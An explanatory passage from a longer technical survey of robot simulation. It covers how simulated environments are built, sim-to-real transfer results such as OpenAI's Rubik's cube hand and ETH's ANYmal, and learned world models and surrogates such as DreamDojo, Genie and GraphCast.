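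The most interesting test of ComFree-Sim used a real robot hand, which had to turn a cube, a toy duck, a tin and a cylinder to target positions. A controller chose each movement by simulating 256 possible sequences of actions. Each decision took 14 to 28 milliseconds with ComFree-Sim, compared with 34 to 69 with MuJoCo Warp. The success rates are based on only 20 attempts each, but the hand succeeded more often with ComFree-Sim in all eight tasks, by an average of 27 percentage points. In one type of rotation with the tin, for example, it succeeded in 65% of attempts with ComFree-Sim and 15% with MuJoCo Warp. The final position errors were similar, so the hand probably did better because it could correct its movements more often.

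Speed helped less in a test with simulated humanoids. The team used each engine to plan movements, then carried them out in the ordinary version of MuJoCo, a setup that favours MuJoCo Warp. ComFree-Sim planned four of the five movements faster than MuJoCo Warp, but its position errors were 12% to 68% larger. When the humanoid had to push a box, ComFree-Sim was slower, and the error in the box's position was about 70% larger.

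## How simulated environments are built and how policies transfer

Before a physics engine can simulate a world, somebody has to specify the robot, the objects, the task and the sensors, and decide how much they should vary between episodes. Two papers from 2019 describe this work in detail. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al.) describes how a team at OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand to turn the faces of the cube. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee et al.) describes how a team at ETH Zurich trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to run and to get up after a fall. Both teams trained their policies entirely in simulation and then ran them on real robots.

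### The robot and the objects

A robot model lists the robot's rigid parts, their shapes and masses, and the joints that connect them. The manufacturer's design files contain most of this information, and modern design software can often export it automatically. *Isaac Lab* converts two common robot formats, URDF and MJCF, into USD, a Pixar format that also stores materials and cameras. It also includes ready-made robots and objects, so a team with a popular robot may have little modeling to do.

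Design files are incomplete, however. Hwangbo and colleagues expected errors of up to about 20% in their estimates of mass and inertia because the files left out cables and electronics. The OpenAI team found a structural mistake in its hand model. The two outer joints of each simulated finger turned by roughly the same amount, but in the real hand, as in a human one, the inner of the two bends first. Changing the mass or friction values could not correct this, so the team added simulated tendons and pulleys and adjusted them until the joints followed recordings from the real hand.

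Objects can take just as much care to model. OpenAI's simulated Rubik's cube has 26 rigid pieces and 66 degrees of freedom. When the pieces were perfect cubes, the faces jammed unless they lined up almost exactly, so the team shaved 1.4 millimetres off the edges of each 1.9-centimetre piece. It made only a rough attempt to match the friction and other properties of a real cube.

Software can now reconstruct many objects from camera images. Jia and colleagues' pipeline for GS-Playground separates the objects from the background, fills in the background behind them, and produces a realistic appearance and a collision shape for each object. *GASE* (2026) describes a similar system that scans a room with an array of panoramic cameras. In manipulation and navigation tests on real robots, policies trained in the resulting scenes performed within 10% of policies trained only on real data.

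A single photograph may be enough to build a simulation of a tabletop. *DEXTERA* (2026) tested scenes reconstructed from one image by replaying motions between simulation and reality, and the physical robots succeeded in 343 of 390 attempts (88%). This is good evidence that the simulated shapes and positions were accurate enough for those tasks, but weaker evidence that the masses and frictions were, since a fixed motion can succeed with a range of both.

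Images reveal little about how heavy, slippery or stiff an object is, or which parts of it move. *D-REX* (2026), a study of grasping, therefore uses an object's reconstructed shape and position only as the starting point for estimating its physical properties. Aljalbout and colleagues say that methods for inferring moving parts from video still leave a considerable gap.

### Measuring the real system

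System identification means measuring a real system to set the simulator's parameters. Engineers send the same commands to the real robot and the simulated one, then search for the parameters ξ that minimize the difference in their motion:

Σ ‖s_sim,t(ξ) − s_real,t‖²

Here ξ includes quantities such as mass, friction and delay, and the sum runs over the recorded times t.

This search can only adjust effects that the simulator already models, which was a serious problem for the robot ANYmal. Each of its 12 joints has a motor that acts through a spring, and several layers of software add delays. Hwangbo and colleagues spent more than a week tuning an equation-based model of these joints, but the real robot fell before completing one step when it ran a policy trained with that model. A policy trained with ideal motors, which deliver the requested torque instantly, failed in the same way.

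The team replaced the motor equations with a small neural network. To collect data, they moved the robot's feet up and down at many heights and frequencies for less than four minutes. The 12 joints, each sampled 400 times a second, supplied more than a million examples. The network learned to predict a joint's torque from the recent history of its speed and position error. Its average error on held-out recordings was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for the ideal motor model. The simulator still used ordinary rigid-body equations for the rest of the robot.

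When the recorded motions covered too narrow a range of frequencies, the simulated robot began to oscillate unnaturally during training. Even with good data, the error rose to 0.97 newton-metres on the trained policies' movements, which differed from the recordings. That was still about a sixth of the ideal motor's error on the same movements.

### Tasks and rewards written by people and by language models

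A task needs a starting state, a reward and a rule for ending the episode. OpenAI's robot hand received a reward for moving the cube closer to its goal, 5 extra points for reaching the goal, and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. Finding such rules takes trial and error. Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that an experienced person needs about two days to design the reward for walking. The reward for getting up took about a week, mainly because safety concerns, such as avoiding hard impacts and fast leg swings, are hard to express as a number.

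Language models can do much of this work. Eureka, a 2023 system, uses a language model to write reward functions in code, trains a policy with each one, and has the model revise the most successful function. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of robot hands, reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. Its successor, DrEureka, also chooses how much to vary the simulator, and matched human-designed settings for manipulation with robot hands. Rewards suit automation because the simulator can test each version without human help, although a person still has to define the score used to choose the best one.

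Other systems write entire tasks. *V-CAGE* (2026) reviews several, one of which generates demonstrations for up to hundreds of tasks involving objects with moving parts. *AnyTask* (2025) uses language models to write both the tasks and the programs that collect training data. It reports that policies trained on this synthetic data worked on a real robot without further training (zero-shot transfer). *SimEX* (2026) describes a system that writes variations of a task, with tests for success, in a simulated copy of the robot's workspace. The system uses the failures to improve a library of robot skills.

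*Any2Act* (2026) shows that a person may need to provide little input. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra receives one image from the robot's head camera, an instruction, and a catalogue of simulated objects. For each visible object, the model picks a match from the catalogue and gives an approximate position, the side the object is resting on, and anything supporting it. A program builds the scene in MuJoCo, which calculates the exact heights and contacts. The model then writes a plan in which each step includes checks, such as whether an object is upright or inside its container.

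This division of labour makes sense because language models are better at recognizing a pack of wipes than at computing the forces on it. But the method depends on the catalogue, and someone still has to verify that the checks measure the right thing. To test pouring on a real robot, *DexSim2Real* (2026) uses a scale and counts an attempt as successful only if at least 70% of the contents reach the target.

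### Sensor noise and delays

Errors in real sensors depend on the scene. For example, a depth camera becomes less accurate with distance and loses data at the edges of objects. Aljalbout and colleagues say that many simulators instead add random noise of a fixed average size. Motors are also hard to simulate, because manufacturers often build in filters and safety limits that users can't inspect. Teams can avoid some of these problems by choosing inputs that are easier to simulate, such as depth images instead of colour images.

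The OpenAI team added two kinds of noise to the hand's measurements. One stayed the same throughout an episode, like the error from a misaligned sensor, and the other changed at every step. The team also simulated delayed actions and slack in the joints.

The team trained a neural network on artificial images to estimate the cube's position and orientation. When the training images did not vary in lighting, materials and camera angles, the average orientation error was 4° in simulation but 129° on real images, no better than random guessing, which would be off by about 127°. When they did vary, the error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

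### Training on many simulators at once

Domain randomization applies the same idea to the whole simulator. Designers choose a probability distribution p over the parameters ξ, and the program draws new values for each episode. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average return:

π* = argmax E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p

J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π in a simulator with parameters ξ. The policy can work in reality if its training conditions were close enough to the real ones.

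One drawback of this method is excessive caution. Suppose a robot holds a 300-gram mug between two fingertips. Each finger must press with at least 1.47/μ newtons to support it, where μ is the friction coefficient. That is 1.6 newtons if μ is 0.9, but 4.9 newtons if μ is 0.3. A policy that can't measure the friction must use 4.9 newtons on both mugs to be sure of holding them, which is three times what the rougher one needs. That force is harmless to a ceramic mug but might crush a paper cup. Training to maximize average reward also doesn't guarantee safety in rare cases. If very slippery mugs appear in only 1% of episodes, dropping them may reduce the average reward less than squeezing every other cup too hard.

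The method also requires more training. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch with different fixed amounts of variation, the policies trained with more variation took longer to learn. They suspect that training would fail with enough variation, because an untrained policy would almost never succeed.

They avoided this with automatic domain randomization. Training starts in a single simulator that matches measurements of the real hand. The program repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. The range grows if the average result is good enough and shrinks if it is poor. By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

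The team compared this method with manually chosen ranges on a simpler task, turning a solid block to a series of target orientations. Both policies trained for nearly 14 days on the same amount of hardware. In simulation, the manually tuned policy averaged 42.5 successes out of 50, slightly more than the automatic policy's 40.5. In ten trials on the real hand, the manually tuned policy averaged 2.7 successes, compared with 13.3 for the automatic one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to manual tuning because the team hadn't updated the old ranges after changing the hand, although the automatic method was meant to avoid that work.

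A policy with memory can avoid some of the caution by inferring the physical properties of its current environment as it acts, a process called system identification. OpenAI's policy learned to do a rough form of this. In simulation, it took about 5.6 seconds for its first flip of the cube and about 4 seconds after practice, and it slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory mid-episode. A small network trained on the contents of the memory could predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with more than 80% accuracy. It did little better than chance for the cube's mass, perhaps because mass matters less for this task.

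### Other ways to close the gap

System identification uses measurements of the real robot to build one accurate simulator, instead of covering many possible ones as randomization does. The policy can then be less cautious, but it may fail if the measurements are wrong or the robot changes. Most teams combine the two methods. For example, Hwangbo and colleagues carefully measured ANYmal's motors, then trained on 30 versions of the robot in which the mass of each part varied by up to 15%.

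A learned correction is useful when the simulator's equations leave something out. ANYmal's motor network is one example. Aljalbout and colleagues describe others that add missing aerodynamic forces to a simulated fast drone or adjust the simulated motion of a soft, air-driven arm. Another approach corrects the robot's commands so that the real machine moves as the simulated one did. All of these need recordings from the real system, and there is little reason to trust a correction far outside the recorded conditions.

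Fine-tuning on the real robot continues the policy's training with real attempts, so nobody has to identify what the simulator got wrong. But these attempts are slow and wear out the machine. A less demanding alternative is co-training, which adds a limited number of real demonstrations to the simulated data. In *DEXTERA*, co-training raised the average real-world success rate of the best of three types of policy from 56.5% to 67.5%. Each condition had only 20 physical trials, so one extra success would change a result by five percentage points. But co-training helped in 17 of 18 comparisons, which is very unlikely to be luck.

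### Two results from 2019

The Rubik's cube project used far more computing than most robotics research of its time. Training ran for several months on 64 V100 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. That total covers training across many changes to the simulator and the policy.

Ordinary software computed the solution to the cube, and the policy only had to carry out the moves. A full scramble required 26 quarter turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, for a total of 43 successful steps. The best policy completed all 43 in two of ten trials, and at least half of them in six. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured its face angles. When the system had to determine the angles from cameras, it completed half the scramble in two of ten trials and never finished. Both versions also used motion capture to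 locate the fingertips.

A 20% success rate over 43 steps corresponds to about 96% success on each step, because 0.96⁴³ is roughly 0.2. The main difficulty was therefore avoiding a mistake for 43 steps in a row. With only two successes in ten trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

The ETH team needed only a personal computer with one GPU, and each training session took at most 11 hours. ANYmal reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record and close to the 1.58 it reached in simulation. It also got up from all nine fallen positions the team tried, including one almost upside down. Nine successes don't prove the method is completely reliable, since a robot that succeeded 72% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting up nine times in a row.

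The simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time, so 11 hours would produce at most about 15 months of experience, or about a ten-thousandth of what the hand accumulated.

### Transfers in 2025 and 2026

Simulation is now the usual way to train walking robots. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), a later version of the ETH robot climbed onto a platform 0.9 metres high, using the full torque of some of its motors. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) says training in simulation has led to widespread industrial use of four-legged and humanoid robots.

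Researchers working on humanoids have moved on to copying whole-body human movement. The policy receives a recording of a person and has to make the robot follow it without falling. *Humanoid-GPT* (2026) tested a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, on four dances not in the training data, and the tracking errors were close to those in simulation. *OmniTrack* (2026) found the same for six varied motion clips. Careful selection can also reduce the data required. *LIMMT* (2026) removed physically unrealistic motions and trained a policy on a selected 10% of the motion data, and the policy worked on a real G1 without fine-tuning.

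These are strong results, but tracking error measures how closely the robot follows a motion, not how often it falls. *AGILE* (2026) reports that all five of its humanoid tasks, including standing up and dancing, worked on real hardware, but it bases this on demonstrations rather than measured trials. The main failures during development came from inaccurate models of motors and contact, and from policies that commanded movements the real motors couldn't produce.

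Results are less reliable when a humanoid also has to handle objects. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained policies in reconstructed scenes, using simulated variations of human demonstrations. This raised the real-world success rate from 23% to 69% across five settings that tested generalization, without additional real demonstrations.

Robot hands also fail often. In *ContactExplorer* (2026), a robot hand had to uncover an object in a pile and move it to a target. A training method that rewards trying new kinds of contact raised its success rate on the whole task from 3% to 33%. *HANDFUL* (2026) tested a hand that had to hold one object while doing something else, such as pressing a button. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) measured how many times a hand could turn a cube to a new orientation before dropping it.

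| Task on the real robot | Source | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncover an object | *ContactExplorer* | 30 | 77% success |
| Uncover it and move it to a target | *ContactExplorer* | 30 | 33% success |
| Hold one object and push another | *HANDFUL* | 15 | 67% success |
| Hold one object and pull a drawer | *HANDFUL* | 15 | 40% success |
| Hold one object and pick up a second | *HANDFUL* | 15 | 27% success |
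| Turn a cube repeatedly, trained on that hand | *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation* | 10 | 2.0 turns on average before a drop |
| Turn a cube repeatedly, trained on several hands | *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation* | 10 | 1.1 turns on average before a drop |

The results for turning a cube are surprisingly low, given that OpenAI's best policy averaged 32 successful turns of a block in 2019. They show that turning an object in the hand has not become routine, but they don't show that the field has gone backwards, because the two projects used different hands and probably very different amounts of computing. The policy trained on several hands may have been more cautious because it had to learn movements that were safe for all of them. But with only ten trials each, the difference between the two policies could be due to chance.

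### Where a crude simulator is enough

A crude simulator can be enough to train a robot to walk on hard ground, because the robot touches the world at only a few points and can correct its mistakes quickly. If a foot slips slightly, motion sensors detect the change and the next step can restore the robot's balance. The policy depends mostly on properties of the robot's own body, which engineers can measure in advance. ANYmal's simulator treated the robot as rigid parts, but it needed an accurate motor model because every movement depended on the motors.

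Manipulation leaves less room for error. An object's weight and friction are often unknown, the fingers block the camera's view, and a dropped object usually ends the attempt. Long tasks make this worse because small errors at each stage add up. The Rubik's cube project sometimes succeeded with a crude model of the cube, but it made up for the inaccuracy with an enormous amount of varied experience.

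Touch is difficult to simulate because a fingertip's sensor readings depend on how its soft surface deforms. Calculating this in detail would require simulating many points on every finger in thousands of parallel simulations. *Closing the Reality Gap* uses a faster, approximate model of touch instead. It also measures how the electric current in each motor relates to the torque it produces, so that the hand can estimate its grip force. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, this combination produced the first grip-force control to transfer directly from simulation. *Closing the Reality Gap* argues that the potential of simulation for robot hands is "currently underrated". That may be right, since an accurate motor model, one of the main parts of the paper's method, is also what made ANYmal's policies transfer.

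Soft materials are slow to simulate and have unknown properties. A camera can't measure how stiff a mattress is, and the stiffness may vary from place to place. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) tested a humanoid on a soft mattress, a surface it had never encountered in training. The robot could crouch and move its arms with both feet planted, but the researchers concluded that stable walking would require dedicated training.

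Wear is hard to simulate because it develops over weeks or months, while each simulated episode usually lasts seconds or minutes. Designers can vary friction and slack in the joints, but they need to know which properties will change. Even upgrading a robot can make a policy less reliable. When Akkaya and colleagues tested an old block-turning policy on their updated hand, which had many replaced or improved parts, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0. But ANYmal's policies kept working through three months of heavy use, even after the team added about 2 kilograms of equipment and a drive with a spring three times as stiff.

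Memory can help a policy partly compensate for damage. When the OpenAI team disabled a random joint of the simulated hand mid-episode, failures jumped and then declined as the policy adapted. Even when the joint had been broken from the start, the hand never performed as well as an undamaged one.

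## Simulators learned from data

A physics engine can simulate only what someone has written equations for, and someone has to measure the physical properties of each object. Researchers can avoid much of this work by training a neural network on records of how things behave. A world model learns from recorded data, usually video, to predict what follows from an action. A surrogate learns to reproduce the output of a slower numerical simulation, such as a weather model. Both work best in situations that resemble their training data.

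### Predicting the next frames

Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, describe a world model for robots developed mainly at NVIDIA. It starts with a camera image and a list of robot movements, and generates a video of what the camera would show next. Formally, it samples the next state from a probability distribution that depends on the current state and the action:

sₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ)

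An engine's state lists positions and speeds, but here the state is just one or more frames of video.

The program first compresses the video, because predicting every pixel directly would take too much computation. *Cosmos 3* (2026), the report on a newer family of NVIDIA world models, describes an encoder that turns each patch of 32 × 32 pixels, across four consecutive frames, into one token (a list of numbers). Four frames at 640 × 480 pixels contain 3.7 million colour values, which the encoder reduces to 300 tokens.

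The network then predicts the next tokens by removing noise. During training, the program mixes the real next frames x with random noise ε in a proportion τ between 0 and 1. The network u has to work out the direction from the frames to the noise, and training minimizes

‖u(x_τ, τ, c) − (ε − x)‖², with x_τ = (1 − τ)x + τε

Here c contains the earlier frames and the actions. To generate a video, the program starts from pure noise and moves a little in the opposite direction at each step. The original DreamDojo takes 35 steps, and a faster version takes 4. A decoder turns the finished tokens back into images, and the last frames become the input for the next prediction.

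How the network receives the actions strongly affects its prediction error. In an early design, every group of four frames received the whole list of actions, including future ones. When Gao and colleagues gave each group only its own four actions, the squared pixel error fell by about a quarter on a test of unusual movements, such as reaching for an object and missing it.

Most video comes without any record of actions. For example, a clip of someone wiping a table doesn't include the angles of their joints. DreamDojo therefore trains a separate network to summarize the change between two consecutive frames in 32 numbers, and to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and those numbers. Since 32 numbers can't describe a whole picture, the network has to use them for the most important changes, which in first-person video are mostly the person's movements. The world model then trains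 on these numbers as if they were actions. To adapt the model to a particular robot, DreamDojo replaces the layer that takes actions as input and continues training on that robot's recorded commands.

In two tests with unfamiliar objects, these inferred actions gave about 88% and 75% of the improvement that the team got by measuring hand positions with gloves or a headset. The improvement itself was small, with squared pixel errors only 7% and 9% lower than those of a model that had no pretraining on human video.

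### Drift, hidden objects and unfamiliar actions

In ordinary training, the network predicts from real frames. In use, it predicts from its own output, which contains small errors unlike anything in the recordings. Suppose each round of prediction multiplies the existing error by a and adds a new error ε:

eₙ₊₁ = a eₙ + ε

A minute of video at ten frames per second takes 150 rounds of four frames. If ε is 0.1%, the final error is about 5% for a = 0.98, 15% for a = 1, and 92% for a = 1.02. The error in a long video therefore depends heavily on whether the network corrects earlier mistakes or amplifies them. To encourage correction, Gao and colleagues trained the fast version on its own output. This version generated up to 49 frames in a row, and the training score covered only the last 13.

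A physics engine's errors also grow in chaotic systems, but its equations keep a rigid mug's shape and mass fixed. An ordinary video model has no such rules, so a mug it generates can gradually turn into a bowl.

The team says a person can interact with DreamDojo for more than a minute without degradation, meaning that the video stays sharp and responsive, though it may not match reality. In one-minute tests against real recordings, the fast version's accuracy corresponded to a typical pixel error of about 22% of the full brightness range, compared with 20% for the original version. In other tests, with clips of about five seconds, the smaller DreamDojo model's typical error was 9% to 12%. Pixel error is a harsh measure because an object a centimetre out of place counts as wrong both where it appears and where it should be, but a centimetre is also enough to make a robot miss a grasp.

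In a world model of this kind, objects can change while they are out of view. An engine stores every object whether or not a camera shows it, but the world model has only the frames in its memory. The original DreamDojo uses a single frame. If the robot's arm covers a pear in that frame, the network has no record of the pear and may generate something else when the arm moves away. The fast version uses 12 frames, or about 1.2 seconds, and can restore objects that were briefly hidden.

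Earlier game simulators had the same problem. Willison (2024) describes Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft that created a new world whenever the player looked straight up or down. heise online's *Genie 3* reports that GameNGen, an imitation of the game Doom, lost track of unseen enemies and the remaining ammunition after a few seconds.

A longer memory takes more computation because, in a standard design, the network compares each new token with every token in memory. With Cosmos 3's compression, video at 1280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames per second produces about 5,400 tokens per second, or 324,000 per minute. Even unlimited memory would not reveal properties that never appeared on camera, such as the weight of a closed box, so the model could make the box heavy on one lift and light on the next.

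World models are weakest on actions that rarely occur in their data. Most robot recordings show experts succeeding, so they contain few near misses. Gao and colleagues say that earlier models often failed to respond to unusual actions, and that their own model still performs poorly on slapping and fast waving. When they used it to score policies, the predicted success rates were often higher than the real ones, apparently because the model has trouble generating subtle failures.

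A learned simulator's dependence on its training data is a serious problem for reinforcement learning, because an untrained policy makes many movements that no expert would make. A physics engine calculates a slap with the same equations as a gentle push. The result may be inaccurate, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone filmed a slap.

### World models in late 2026

DreamDojo was trained on 44,711 hours of first-person video of people doing everyday tasks, 15 times as much as the largest dataset used for earlier world models. The team counts 9,869 unique scenes in the video, about 17 times as many as in the most varied robot dataset it lists. It also claims 2,000 times as many scenes as the earlier world-model dataset, but that figure counts each of 1.1 million clips as a separate scene.

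It is unclear how much this volume of video helped. In one experiment, several versions of the model trained for the same number of steps on different mixtures of data. Most of the improvement came from 55 hours of laboratory video. Adding the 43,827 hours of crowdsourced video barely changed the pixel error, even on a test designed to resemble that video. The extra video may help more with longer training. Twelve volunteers did prefer the final models, and in 73.5% of comparisons they judged the larger one more physically correct than the NVIDIA model it started from.

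Pretraining DreamDojo used 256 H100 GPUs, and adapting it to a robot used another 128. The fast version generates 10.81 frames per second at 640 × 480 pixels on one H100, which is roughly real time because the robot recordings have about 10 frames per second. DreamDojo was also used to help a real robot pack fruit. Five versions of a policy each proposed a movement, DreamDojo predicted the results, and a separate network chose the best. This nearly doubled the success rate compared with choosing a proposal at random, although the test covered only ten scenes.

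Cosmos 3 is a more general system that handles text, images, video, sound and actions. NVIDIA describes three sizes, with 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters. It first trained the generating part of the model on 767 million images and 348 million video clips, selected from 7.8 billion images and 3 billion videos. Cosmos 3 represents an action as a change in the position and orientation of the camera and hands, plus the state of the grip, so recordings of cars, people and different robots can train the same network.

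NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 can predict video from actions, infer actions from video, or generate both together and act as a policy. For now, NVIDIA mainly offers it as a source of synthetic data and a starting point for specialized models. The company describes generating complex training environments for agents as a long-term goal.

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that people can explore. According to Speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, Genie 2 did not run in real time, and its worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the newer model runs at 24 frames per second at 720p and that its worlds stay consistent for a few minutes. Genie 3 uses up to a minute of earlier material to generate each frame, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that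 stay consistent*.

Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* says it adds sound and more natural human movement, and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Google DeepMind had already claimed a few minutes of consistency for Genie 3, so the doubling may refer to memory. An agent could practise picking up a mug in two minutes, but not cooking a meal.

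Google DeepMind's web page *Genie 4* reports that objects can drift or change, and that interactions between several independent agents are still hard to model. It gives no figures for training data, speed or hardware. It describes teaching skills to agents such as SIMA, the company's game-playing system, as a future application.

Driving companies have a more immediate use for generated worlds because they can't safely stage many dangerous events. Waymo (2026) describes a version of Genie 3 that generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. In one example, the simulation follows a real drive and then switches to generated data as the car avoids a vehicle going the wrong way. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also mentions scenarios with tornadoes and elephants.

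Recorded driving data helps least with these rare events. Genie 3 may have learned what a tornado looks like from its general video training, but few cars have recorded one with lidar or measured its effect on steering. A simulated tornado can test whether the driving software recognizes the danger, but it is weaker evidence about how the car would handle in the wind.

### Physical laws or appearances

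A network could produce realistic video by learning how forces affect motion or by imitating similar clips. The two explanations predict different results outside the training data. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (Kang et al., 2024) tested these explanations with videos from a simple two-dimensional simulator whose laws were known. The videos showed shapes moving at constant speed, colliding, or following a curved path under gravity.

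The models predicted motion almost perfectly within the range of speeds and sizes they had trained on. They also handled new combinations of familiar elements better as the training data became more varied. But they failed outside the training range, and larger models with more data did not fix this. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, matching colour first, then size, speed and shape. When a test object combined the colour of one training object with the shape of another, it could change shape and keep its colour.

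The study used small models trained on artificial videos, so it doesn't show what a model trained on hundreds of millions of real clips has learned. Broader data also makes the question less urgent, because fewer situations fall outside the training data. However, a policy explores unusual situations during training, and no collection of video covers them all.

Later benchmarks used more realistic scenes. Physics-IQ, a 2025 benchmark, asks a model to continue videos of real experiments. A score of 100% means that the model's continuation matches the real video as closely as two recordings of the same experiment match each other. The best model in the original test scored about 30%. OpenAI's Sora scored 10%, even though its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. On the difficult part of VideoPhy-2, also from 2025, 22% of the best model's videos both followed the instruction and were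 consistent with everyday physics. Models have improved since, so these scores don't measure the systems of late 2026.

The more recent *Cosmos 3* reports progress on recorded robot tasks. After further training on robot data, its largest model scored 26.0 at predicting the video that follows from a robot's actions, compared with 23.0 for an earlier model, Ctrl-World. This result doesn't show whether the model's predictions would follow the same physical laws in unfamiliar tasks.

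Some benchmarks also set a low standard for simulators used in training. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five laws: objects don't move without a force, solids don't deform strangely, liquids flow naturally, objects don't pass through each other, and nothing floats. A simulated mug with half the correct friction could pass all five tests, yet a robot trained on it could learn to grip too hard. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video models reproduce patterns that correlate with physics but do not enforce physical laws.

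Text instructions make the evidence harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that a generated apple may fall because of the scene's dynamics or because the prompt mentions it falling. The same doubt applies to Google DeepMind's robot demonstration with Genie 4, in which a language model, Gemini 4 Argon, plans a task and sends the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation runs. If a caption describes the robot lifting a mug, the video may show a successful lift regardless of what the robot's fingers do. In a training simulator, the robot's commands, not the caption, must determine whether the mug rises.

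### Surrogates for slow simulations

A surrogate's training data comes from a numerical simulation, so its developers can generate more examples where data is sparse and check its predictions against the simulation. Weather models are a partial exception because they usually train on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physics model with millions of observations.

GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of reanalysis data. It predicts the next six hours from two earlier states of the atmosphere, then feeds the prediction back in to forecast further ahead, much as a world model does with video. A ten-day forecast takes less than a minute on one AI chip.

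That is about 14,400 simulated days per day, a hundred times faster than the Earth model that Klocke and colleagues ran on 20,480 chips. Per chip, GraphCast is two million times faster. Its grid cells are about 28 kilometres wide instead of 1.25, which accounts for a factor of about 11,000 by the cube rule that Klocke and colleagues used. Part of the remaining factor of roughly 200 arises because GraphCast leaves out the ocean, ice and vegetation.

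Weather surrogates can fail on events stronger than any in their training data. In a 2025 study, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed the strongest tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, another weather model, and found that it could not accurately forecast the most intense storms. But when they removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the model could apply what it had learned from strong storms in other regions. A surrogate can therefore transfer knowledge between similar cases, but a forecast of an unprecedented storm should not rely on the surrogate alone.

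Chemists use neural networks as surrogates to avoid repeating quantum calculations. The network receives the type and position of each atom and predicts the energy and forces, which a molecular dynamics program uses to move the atoms. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) presents training data for such networks from Meta and its partners. The dataset covers 83 elements and contains more than 140 million calculations made with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum method. They took billions of processor core-hours, which is more than 7 core-hours per calculation on average.

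Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which helped lead the project, says networks trained on such data can give results of similar quality about 10,000 times faster. This brings some of the accuracy of quantum mechanics to simulations that would otherwise need a simple force field.

Even OMol25 leaves large gaps. Its largest systems contain 350 atoms, while a single protein in water can involve tens of thousands. *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) Dataset and Models* (2025) identifies crystals made of molecules as a gap in the open data. It adds new calculations on more than 230,000 candidate crystals, but these use a different approximation of DFT from OMol25, so the two sets of energies aren't directly interchangeable. A material that neither dataset covers may need its own calculations before anyone can trust the surrogate.

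Errors can also build up while a surrogate runs. One badly predicted force can push the atoms into an arrangement unlike any in the training data, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. Generated video drifts in a similar way, but nobody can calculate the correct frames for an event that never happened. Chemists can stop the simulation, calculate the correct forces with DFT and add them to the training data.

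### Paying for a simulation once

Surrogates save computation through amortization, which means paying for an expensive simulation once and using the results many times. Let D be the cost of the training data, T the cost of training the network, c the cost of one slow calculation and c′ the cost of one prediction. The surrogate becomes cheaper after N uses, where

N = (D + T) / (c − c′)

For OMol25, D is 140 million times the compute needed for an average calculation. If training and prediction take little compute by comparison, the surrogate starts to save compute overall after about 140 million predictions on systems of similar size. A molecular dynamics program needs a new set of forces for every femtosecond, so a single 140-nanosecond simulation would require that many predictions. Since Meta has released the data and the models, other laboratories can use them without repeating the calculations.

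Reinforcement learning suits amortization even better because it repeats similar steps many times. Simulating a billion control steps of fully resolved water would take about 900 chip-years. If a surrogate could learn from a million of those steps, or 5.6 hours of simulated pouring, generating its training data would take about 11 chip-months. Nobody knows whether a million steps would be enough for every flask, mug and liquid. ANYmal's motor network shows that learning once and reusing the result can work for a narrow problem.

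A learned simulator loses its speed advantage if the agent keeps finding situations that the training data doesn't cover, because each one requires more slow simulation. It also reproduces the errors of the simulator that generated its data, such as the errors density functional theory (DFT) makes in predicting the speed of some chemical reactions.

### Compared with hand-written engines

The table shows how much GPU time one simulated second takes, using figures for the engines described earlier. The hardware and tasks vary, so only large differences are meaningful. The humanoid figure includes learning, and the GS-Playground figure assumes 50 images per simulated second.

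| Simulator | Hardware | GPU-seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab humanoid, no camera | RTX 4090 | 0.0006 |
| GS-Playground, 640 × 480 images | RTX 4090 | 0.005 |
| BiGym 2.0, one copy with small images | High-end GPU | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| DreamDojo, fast version | H100 | 0.9 |
| DreamDojo, original version | H100 | 3.7 |
| Glass of stirred water, fully resolved | GH200 | 1,440 |

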